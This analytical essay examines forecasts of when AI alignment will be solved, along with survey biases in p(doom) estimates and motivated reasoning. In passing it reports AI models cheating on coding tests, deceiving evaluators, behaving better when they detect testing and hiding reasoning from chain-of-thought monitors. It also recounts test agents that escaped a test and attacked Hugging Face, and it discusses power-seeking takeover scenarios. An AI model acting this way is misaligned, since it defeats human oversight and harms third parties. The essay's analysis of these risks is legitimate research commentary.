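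Applying an error of this size to the two-date example shows how much it could matter. The forecaster in that example centred alignment on 2035, with a standard deviation of 6 years, and AGI on 2032, with a standard deviation of 4 years.

- The students took 55.5 / 33.9 ≈ 1.64 times as long as they had predicted.
- Counting from 2026, the alignment date is 9 years away, and 9 × 1.64 ≈ 14.7 years, which moves it to late 2040.
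- The gap between the two dates grows from 3 years to about 8.7, while its standard deviation stays at 7.2.
- Alignment now comes first only if the gap falls 1.21 standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of about 11%, down from 34%.

This calculation moves the alignment date but doesn't widen the uncertainty around it. If we stretch the 6-year standard deviation by the same ratio, the chance is 21% instead of 11%, because a wider spread makes early success more likely. If the AGI forecast has the same bias, so that both dates and both standard deviations stretch by a factor of 1.64, the chance returns to exactly 34%. The planning fallacy makes this forecaster too hopeful only if it affects the alignment date more than the AGI date.

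It is hard to say whether AGI timelines should be lengthened by a similar ratio. Most forecasters since 2021 have underestimated AI progress, which suggests that their timelines don't need lengthening. But progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and at that pace events would take about 1.5 times as long as in the scenario, which is close to the students' ratio.

### Is a thesis a fair comparison?

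Unlike students estimating when they will finish a thesis, alignment researchers can't ask anyone who has solved the problem how long it took, and they don't agree on what would count as solving it. OpenAI's definition, in a footnote to its announcement, required a solution to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety communities. This is stricter than requiring a method that works, and it depends on what other people believe.

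Without an agreed standard for when alignment is solved, people could err in either direction. A company under commercial pressure could claim success too early, or experts could go on doubting a method that works. Leike raised a similar worry in 2023, when he told Filan that the scary case was a system that was probably aligned, with a few experts still worried and a great deal of money to be made by deploying it.

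The figure of 55.5 days also can't include theses that students never finished. This probably makes little difference for theses, but some open research problems stay open for centuries, so a ratio of 1.64 may be far too small for alignment. It could also be too large, because the students' tools didn't improve while they wrote, whereas alignment researchers may get better and better help from AI. The 11% is useful only for showing, not as an estimate, that an ordinary overrun, of a kind people fall into even on a familiar task with a few weeks to go, would be enough to change the answer.

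Buehler and his colleagues also found that people who predicted *someone else's* completion time tended to guess too late. Most Metaculus forecasters are presumably not doing alignment research themselves, so if the study is a reason to distrust a laboratory's schedule, it is also some reason to think these outsiders are too pessimistic. The study is less relevant to Leike's 85%, since the planning fallacy is about how long things take and he gave no date.

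### Why some researchers became more hopeful

Arguments about alignment in late 2025 and early 2026 focused more on how hard the problem is than on when it would be solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two changes of mind. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

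The first of Garriga-Alonso's two main reasons is that language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they pick up a good understanding of human values before anyone tries to align them. Researchers in the 2010s had expected advanced AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, as game-playing systems did, and it wasn't clear how anyone would teach human values to such a system.

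His second reason is that developers can make mistakes and correct them. Garriga-Alonso thinks no new model will suddenly become powerful enough to take over, because new models need enormous amounts of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far been only somewhat better than their predecessors. The old fear was that such a jump would leave humanity only one chance to get alignment right. Garriga-Alonso says in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that he is fairly but not fully convinced, and he invites people to attack the weak points in his argument.

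In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026), who now works at Anthropic, makes a more detailed case for hope. Early in 2025, models trained heavily with reinforcement learning (which rewards successful results) were cheating on programming tests and deceiving people in evaluations. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". Anthropic measures misbehaviour by having one AI system set up tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judge how the tested model behaves. By this measure, the models that Anthropic released in September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those from May, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time.

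One worry about this evidence is that a model might behave well only because it detects that it's being tested. Leike thinks this effect is real but fairly small. When Anthropic removed some training data that had made one model more suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and also misbehaved less. This result is decent evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but it comes from the company that trained the model, and Leike calls the measure very imperfect. He also says he can speak only for Anthropic's models.

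### What nobody has tested yet

The people who disagree with Garriga-Alonso mostly accept that today's models behave fairly well. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, describes current models as pretty well aligned. He leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. He argues that people can correct a model's mistakes now because they can still read what it did and see whether it was bad. He worries that they will lose that feedback once a model's work is too complicated for them to check.

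At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger had given probabilities for three ways that alignment could go catastrophically wrong, so we can see how much the good news changed his mind.

| Possible cause of catastrophic misalignment | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model on its own | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Further training accidentally selects a misaligned "character" | 10–15% | No new number; he has seen only the easy version |
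| Training on long real-world tasks rewards seeking power and resources | 20–25% | No new number; still his greatest concern |

Hubinger lowered his estimate for only the smallest of the three causes, which he had never considered the main danger. The third cause is training a model on tasks such as running a company for months, where gaining money and influence helps it succeed. He says developers have not yet done much training of this kind but are clearly moving towards it. If he is right, several years of good behavior by models is weak evidence about the risk that worries him most.

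Leike agrees with much of this. He writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet, and that aligning superintelligence remains unsolved. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that a lot starts to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, doubts there will be enough time to learn from mistakes before AGI.

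Leike and Hubinger disagree about how many of the hard problems in alignment humans must solve themselves. Leike argues that humans only need to build an AI researcher about as good as they are, which they can trust and whose work they can still check, and that it can then align a superintelligence. Hubinger considers this a very good plan, but he thinks automation will probably be gradual, so humans may still be doing much of the research when the hard problems arrive. Aligning the automated researcher may also require solving some of those problems first. And if companies are racing, there may not be time to leave everything to the end.

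A reader replying to Leike's essay raised another difficulty. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. A thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes and would be poor at catching them in each other's work. Forecasters who aren't independent have the same problem. It is worse for the copies if their errors are subtle misjudgements spread through all the research. Running more copies would then produce more results without making them much more trustworthy.

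Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor, and Greenblatt think much depends on effort. Russell believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, since they would need to make their systems millions of times safer. Greenblatt has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%. On this view, forecasting when alignment will be solved also requires forecasting politics.

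### Evidence from later in 2026

All the hopeful statements above date from before July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither Dalrymple's 5–8% nor Leike's optimism should be read as a reaction to that attack.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, did take the attack into account in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He noted that the agents respected the limit against manipulating people but ignored others that they should have inferred from their training. This looks like the kind of failure Hubinger had described, in which good behaviour does not carry over to new situations, though people did catch it.

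Pachocki also has good news. He says that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI is becoming less able to check such claims by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing what a model writes there, so that training gives it no direct reason to hide anything. This is becoming less dependable for three reasons:

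- models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise;
- they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning;
- they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

If both trends continue, models may become better aligned while it gets harder to show that they are, which would push back the date when anyone could call the methods reliable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026) similarly argues that alignment is improving as models become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

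Hanania (2026), a political commentator, did not take the summer's events as bad news for alignment. *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* compares most of the alarming incidents to crash-testing a car after removing its seatbelts and airbags, since companies had switched off many of the usual safeguards. He has a point that such tests exaggerate the danger of the product customers use. The analogy is weaker for the Hugging Face incident, because the agents escaped the test and attacked a real company. Hanania also argues that alignment is a process with no endpoint. If so, there is no date to forecast, and we should ask instead whether safety is keeping up with capability at any given time.

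Later in September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its given limits in internal tests. This is evidence that OpenAI still could not dependably align its best models. It is also evidence that the company could find a problem before release and would act on it, which is how Garriga-Alonso expects alignment to succeed. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. It may have fixed the fault within weeks, or found a way to release a model that still had it.

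The evidence on automated research is more encouraging for Leike's plan, though mixed. He wrote in January that Claude was producing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts that people had previously checked. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a human to step in at least once, and researchers gave agents very little of the high-level planning.

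Under the schedule Leike gave in 2023, the team would have mostly finished its automated alignment researcher by about July 2026. He said then that it should do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because people would otherwise remain the bottleneck. OpenAI's figures cover its research in general, not only alignment, but they suggest the company was well short of that in September. Even so, AI had become much more useful for research in three years than many people would have guessed in 2023, and without the team that was supposed to make it happen. Reaching the milestone a year or two late would be a fairly ordinary overrun.

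Judgement still seems hard to automate. In January, Leike wrote that Anthropic had worked for much of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where there is no clear way to mark an answer right or wrong, and had made little progress. He suggests getting around this by having models try many ideas and filtering the results. That may work for finding promising experiments, but it seems less likely to work for deciding whether a superintelligence is safe, because that is itself a fuzzy task.

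### Pessimistic expectations that also failed

Several of the people quoted here changed their minds before the summer, mostly becoming more optimistic. Leike went from 60% to 85% between 2022 and 2023, became nervous in early 2025, and by January 2026 was more optimistic than he had ever been. Dalrymple's estimate fell by a factor of about seven. These people already knew the field well, so such large changes suggest that their earlier estimates were much less certain than they appeared, and the new ones may be too. News reports also tend to pick out people who have changed their minds dramatically, so these examples don't show how the whole field moved.

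Some of the fears behind the earlier numbers have not come true. In 2019, leading AI researchers were debating whether AI could ever understand human values, and today's language models can discuss them in detail. Leike told Filan that when he first worked on training AI from human feedback, he thought there was a reasonable chance he wouldn't get it to work in any useful time. The method became a standard way of training chatbots, and people preferred the answers of an early model trained with it to those of an ordinary model a hundred times its size. Greenblatt says that basic methods for using AI to help supervise AI have worked better than he expected. On questions like these, alignment researchers were too pessimistic, just as forecasters were too cautious about test scores.

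As early as October 2023, the machine learning researcher Quintin Pope said he thought alignment was "basically solved", in a debate recorded in Shapira's *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. Three years later, OpenAI's chief scientist plainly doesn't think alignment is solved, though Pope could reply that models have turned out about as friendly as he expected.

Nearly all the fears that proved wrong were about systems that people have since built, so they are limited evidence about the other fears. A prediction that human feedback won't work on a chatbot can turn out to be wrong within a few years, but nobody can test the same prediction about a superintelligence until someone builds one. This is part of the reason the most pessimistic forecasts about alignment haven't been disproved.

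## How wording, method and selection move the numbers

Even without outcomes to score forecasts against, researchers can test whether a question's wording changes how similar people answer it. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and her team randomly assigns respondents different versions of many questions. The groups that get each version should have similar hopes, fears and financial interests, so these can't explain a large gap between their answers.

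### Two names for nearly the same thing

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these surveys, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. Some of them forecast HLMI, which covers every task that human workers do, and others forecast the full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. The forecast for full automation was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. This is surprising because jobs are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI.

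| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, as summarised in a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

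Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To get these dates, Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. People often call the dates medians, but they aren't the middle respondent's answer.

Grace and her colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which should make the HLMI date earlier. Before asking about full automation, they also asked when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had people think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured such a job will probably give a later date.

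The word "every" may also distort forecasts. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast was a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks humans are paid for within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. If the last few per cent of tasks take as long to automate as all the others, a forecast date for "every task" depends heavily on which of those last tasks a person thinks of.

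### Asking for a date or for a probability

Grace's team also varied the question format. Half the researchers got three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years would pass before HLMI was that likely. The other half got three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability that HLMI would arrive within each. The 50% point was 17 years away for those who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. Using only one format would have produced a headline date of about 2040 or about 2057. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same, which looks slightly low next to this 17-year gap.

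The same survey also produced a less direct forecast. Researchers estimated how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and Grace's team extrapolated that rate. The median projection was 19 years, so the survey gives 17, 19, 34 or 93 years, depending on the question.

Combining the answers doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on how they are combined. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Taken alone, the 2023 answers about HLMI gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2047.

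Changes over time are easier to trust because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical. The forecast date for HLMI barely moved from 2016 to 2022, whereas it would have moved later each year if the old joke that AI is always twenty years away were true. The date then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

Yet the researchers' forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model, moved only 1.0 years earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. This is partly because most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their forecasts could not move 13 years earlier. Still, forecasts for the big milestone seem to have shifted with the mood of the year more than forecasts for its components did.

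### Five per cent of what?

AI Impacts worded its p(doom) question in three ways. The general question, given in its *FAQ*, was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version added a 100-year limit, and a third covered only disasters caused by human inability to control advanced AI.

In 2023 the median was 5% for the general question and for the 100-year version, but 10% for the question about losing control. The last figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a disaster. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy and have found it in many other settings. Adding a cause makes an event easier to imagine, so people rate it as more likely.

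A rise in the median from 5% to 10% can overstate how much opinion has changed. People like round numbers, and when many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. This probably happened between the last two surveys. The median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2%, the 2023 figure in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3%. It would therefore be misleading to report that researchers' fears had doubled.

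The mean is much higher than the median because a minority give very high numbers and nobody can answer below zero. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in December 2024 a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. Someone describing the 2023 answers could accurately quote the median of 5% to reassure the public or the mean of 16% to alarm it.

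Date estimates are skewed in the same way. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 170 people in 2012 and 2013 when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do most jobs as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers made the mean decades later, and no answer could be early enough to offset them. Even the mean excluded the seven people who ticked "never".

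Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect in a 2023 study, which AI Impacts discusses. They gave some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These respondents' estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

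Grace doubts that her respondents' 5% means a risk that small. A person who believed in a one-in-a-million risk and felt they had to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that the effect has appeared only once, and that nobody knows which kind of prompt produces better answers. These are fair points, but a method that can change an answer by a factor of a million is a reason to be wary of relying on the difference between 5% and 10%.

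Sometimes the error lies in how answers are reported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the institute at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a critic known as titotal objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share can be very different from the probability that panellists assign to rapid progress. A panellist who is sure that progress won't be rapid might still answer 23% if they expect about a quarter of the panel to disagree.

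### Multiplying the steps

Some forecasters try to avoid a single gut number by breaking the question into parts. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He listed six things that must all happen for AI systems that seek power to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

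- people can build, and afford, powerful AI systems that plan towards goals (65%);
- they have strong incentives to build and use them (80%);
- aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (40%);
- some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways (65%);
- this grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%);
- the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

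The product of these probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10% and has since written about how people should update such estimates.

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the opposite approach in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), listing things that must all go right for humanity to survive. For example, there must be a workable way to use an aligned AI to prevent disaster, a leading developer must know about it and have enough time to carry it out, and the technical work must succeed. He put the chance of doom above 90%.

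An estimate of doom can depend heavily on whether the forecaster lists steps to disaster or conditions for survival. Suppose a forecaster is unsure about six items and gives each a 60% chance. The chance of all six is then 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047, or about 5%. If disaster requires all six, the chance of doom is about 5%. If survival requires all six, the chance of doom is about 95%, even though the forecaster is equally unsure in both cases.

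Longer lists make this worse. Three steps at 60% each multiply to 22%, and ten multiply to 0.6%. A forecaster who splits one 60% step into two equally likely halves should give each half about 77% to keep the product the same, but people seldom feel 17 points more confident just because a step is smaller. Small errors also compound, so raising each of the six steps from 60% to 68% doubles the result to 10%.

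The arithmetic also makes some views sound more extreme than others. To reach a 90% chance of doom through a list like Carlsmith's, a forecaster has to assign each of the six steps a probability of about 98%, which looks overconfident. Someone with a 10% p(doom) would need the same confidence in each condition for survival if they used a list like Soares's.

There are still good reasons to choose one list over another. Bank robbers have to get past the lock, the alarm and the vault, so it makes sense to multiply the chances of each. A chain holds only if every link does, so an engineer multiplies the chances that the links survive. With AI, the right list depends on what would happen if nobody made any special effort. Soares thinks the default is disaster, so survival needs a long run of successes. Garriga-Alonso, who expects alignment by default, should find it more natural to list everything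 that would have to go wrong. They can argue about the default, but their view of it largely determines the estimate before they multiply any probabilities.

One structure can also be nested inside the other. Suppose alignment works only if three separate things succeed, each with an 80% chance. All three succeed 51% of the time, so alignment fails 49% of the time. That 49% could then be a single step in a list like Carlsmith's. A forecaster who doesn't know which list to trust can fill in both and check whether the chances of doom and survival total 100%. In the example with 60% at every step, they total about 10%, so the forecaster can't consistently hold both sets of estimates.

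### Who joins the field

Who answers can change the numbers as much as the question does. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. Suppose that only researchers who gave at least 10% think AI safety is worth a career. About half of them (26 out of 51) also gave at least 25%, so the median in AI safety would be about 25%, compared with 10% in the profession as a whole.

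Nobody in this example has reasoned badly. Honest estimates of something so uncertain will vary, and people with high estimates have more reason to join. Selection can also lower the average estimate at companies that build AI, if people with high estimates refuse to work there. This would happen even if salaries didn't affect anyone's judgement.

A gap between safety researchers' estimates and those of the whole profession doesn't show which group is closer to the truth. If differences between individual estimates are all noise, the average of the whole profession is the better guide, and safety researchers should lower their estimates somewhat. But if some people have high estimates because they noticed a real problem, those people are more likely to become safety researchers.

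Forecasts vary with who is surveyed, as selection would suggest. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues found that the conference a person attended had a significant effect on every forecast, and that people at a conference about human-level AI expected it sooner and with less uncertainty. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean p(doom) of 50.5% among a Harvard audience before the event, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, but they also answered a slightly different question from the researchers, more than two years later.

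In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the mean chance of an existential catastrophe, assuming that human-level machines exist at some point, was 18%. The groups behind this average were very different:

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
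| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 10% | 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

The two groups with the highest estimates had attended conferences that the authors organised or hosted, and were also the most likely to reply. Weighting each group by the number of people invited rather than the number who replied lowers the average from 18% to about 12%. This adjustment still assumes that the 224 or so Greek researchers who didn't reply agreed with the 26 who did.

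### Knowledge and concern

Safety researchers might reply that their estimates are higher because they know more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers some evidence for this from a survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning, whose answers fell into two clusters. One group tended to see AI as a tool that people can control and to agree that we can always turn off a badly behaved system. The other saw future AI as an agent that may resist control and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

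Field also asked how well people knew certain safety ideas, including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field writes in his abstract that 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew the safety ideas were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

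Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, so concern could equally well lead to familiarity. About 9% of his sample were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship on AI risk, and their answers alone would produce some of this pattern. The link is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

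One part of the survey could have separated the two explanations. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings, of which three were warnings about advanced technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. If knowledge raises concern, the warnings should have raised it more than the news article. Opinions hardly moved, and the differences between the readings weren't statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against the idea that ignorance explains scepticism, because few people change their view of the future after five minutes of reading and only 87 participants reached this part of the survey.

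The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about practical machine learning. A sceptic could argue from this that alarm comes from ignorance of how AI works, but that argument would have the same weakness as Field's.

### Who answers the survey

Critics have raised similar doubts about the AI Impacts surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part in 2023 because many questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume HLMI will be built. The three extinction questions quoted above don't include this assumption, but they do introduce the idea of extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part and regretted it because the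 survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, criticised the AI Impacts sample because it drew on authors from six venues but left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that people with less email or a strong wish to be heard were more likely to reply, which would over-represent junior researchers. Others pointed to the project's funding from effective altruist organisations.

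Grace told the magazine that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In the FAQ she defends the survey in more detail. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, the team paid participants, and about 95% of those who started finished, so too few people left on seeing the extinction questions to have changed the median.

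Her best evidence concerns people with no special interest in the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them had given high estimates, removing them would move the median to the old 45th percentile, which was also 5%. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%.

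This is a convincing answer to the charge that activists flooded the survey, but it raises doubts about the quality of the forecasts. If people who can barely remember thinking about the question give the same number as everyone else, 5% may be what many people say when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Dietterich made a similar complaint, saying that most respondents probably weren't doing a careful risk analysis. Grace herself describes the results as rough estimates, but argues that they still refute the claim that nobody working in AI is worried.

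The defence also offers little evidence about the people who never opened the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a response rate of 21% for 2016. The rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. When 85% or more of the invited researchers are missing, a worst-case calculation allows almost any true median. However, the differences in response that AI Impacts could measure would not all make the results more alarming. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did expected HLMI sooner and gave higher estimates of extinction. Women were also less likely to reply, and they expected less extreme outcomes in both directions.

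Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, since these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at those companies. Surveying more company staff would therefore probably make the forecast dates earlier. The effect on p(doom) is harder to guess, because people who expect explosive growth may see more danger, but people who see the most danger may have decided not to work at these companies.

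## How motivated reasoning works, and how large its effects are

Motivated reasoning skews the estimates of individuals, whereas selection can skew a group's estimates even if every member reasons well. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher et al., 2025) distinguishes accuracy goals, which are about being right, from directional goals, which are about reaching a particular conclusion. Someone can have both at once, and psychologists usually call reasoning motivated when the directional goal dominates.

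Almost any preference might create a directional goal. A coffee drinker who reads that coffee is unhealthy may look for flaws in the study just because they enjoy coffee. Hutmacher and colleagues think the effect probably depends on how closely a belief is tied to a person's identity, though they say this needs more testing. If they are right, people who built a career or a circle of friends around a view of AI will defend it harder than people who only hope it is true.

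*Confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour what one already believes, often accompanies motivated reasoning, but the two can have opposite effects. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone presumably hopes to be wrong, so wishful thinking would lower their p(doom), while confirmation bias would keep it high. If they have defended that view in public for years, they may also want to be right, which would give them a motive to keep their estimate high.

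### From a feeling to a conclusion

Motivated reasoning starts when a possible conclusion feels good or bad. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, two political scientists, argue that this feeling comes automatically, before any deliberate thought about the evidence. The feeling can then affect what a person reads, how they judge it and what they remember.

*Feeling validated versus being correct* (2009), by Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, combined 91 studies of what people choose to read, with about 8,000 participants. In a typical study, people chose from a list of articles that supported or challenged something they believed or had done. The odds of choosing a supportive article were 1.92 times the odds of choosing a challenging one, or about 66 supportive choices in every 100. Albarracín saw some hope in this, telling the University of Illinois news bureau that people are willing to seek out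 the other side about one time in three.

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments with 262 students in total. The students gave their views on gun control or affirmative action and then rated the strength of four arguments on each side. Taber and Lodge told them to be as objective as possible and warned them they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Even so, students with strong views rated the arguments for their own side as stronger.

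The students who knew most about politics, and those with the strongest views, also spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked students to list what they had been thinking. The students scrutinized unwelcome arguments much more than welcome ones, listing more thoughts about them, nearly all critical.

*At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto, 2018) combined many studies of political bias and found an average correlation of 0.245 between whether information suited people's politics and how favourably they treated it. This moderate effect is equivalent to people rating the same evidence about half a standard deviation higher when it suits their politics. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, so the two sides were about equally biased.

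People can also be *better* at testing a claim when they don't want it to be true. Researchers have shown this with the Wason selection task, which uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the cards show A, K, 7 and 4, and people have to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an odd number on the back. They should turn over the A and the 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Most people pick the A but miss the 4. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 228 experiments, Ragni and colleagues found that only about a quarter of people chose the card corresponding to the 4.

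Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and the Wason Selection Task*, replaced the task's letters and numbers with claims about people. They misled some participants into thinking that the rule, if true, meant they might die early. About half of those given an unwelcome rule tested it properly, compared with about 15% of the others. Many participants evidently knew how to look for a counterexample, but most didn't bother when the rule was harmless or pleasant.

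This suggests that someone who hopes alignment is easy will be good at finding flaws in arguments for doom, while someone committed to a high p(doom) will be good at finding flaws in reassuring experiments. Both people's criticisms may be correct, and the bias comes from the arguments each accepts without checking.

The evidence that people remember welcome information better is weak. *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?*, which reports a meta-analysis and new experiments, concludes that researchers have found this effect only inconsistently. People often study an unwelcome argument carefully to attack it, and so remember it fairly well.

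A conclusion reached through motivated reasoning tends to feel impartial. Someone who has thought of six objections to an argument can list all six, and may not notice that they never looked for objections to the other side. Taber and Lodge believe that people are largely unaware of this bias and do try to be fair. In their experiments, the bias persisted even when students were told to be objective. That result fits their view, but it doesn't directly measure how fair the students felt.

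### Do people predict what they want?

The direct evidence that people give a higher probability to outcomes they want is weaker than its reputation suggests. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed experiments in which researchers made an outcome more or less desirable and then asked people to predict it.

The effect was clearest in a simple card game. Players knew what share of a deck was marked, stood to win or lose something if a marked card came up, and had to predict whether one would. They said "yes" more often when they wanted a marked card. But when researchers asked for a probability instead, the effect was small and unreliable. If half the deck is marked, either guess is equally likely to be right, so a player can choose the one they hope for without misjudging the odds.

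Since p(doom) is a probability, these results give some reason to doubt that hope directly lowers it. But the card players knew what cards were in the deck, so they had little to interpret. Someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has to decide which arguments matter and how much, and the studies of reading and judging suggest that preferences have more influence on that kind of decision. Anxiety (discussed in a later section) may also make wishful thinking stronger than it is in a card game with small stakes.

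### Findings that have not held up

Later research has cast doubt on some of the best-known claims about motivated reasoning. One is the backfire effect, in which contrary evidence makes people hold a belief more strongly. Researchers found it when they corrected claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but Wood and Porter (2019) could not reproduce it even on fairly similar topics. People usually shift their beliefs at least a little towards the evidence.

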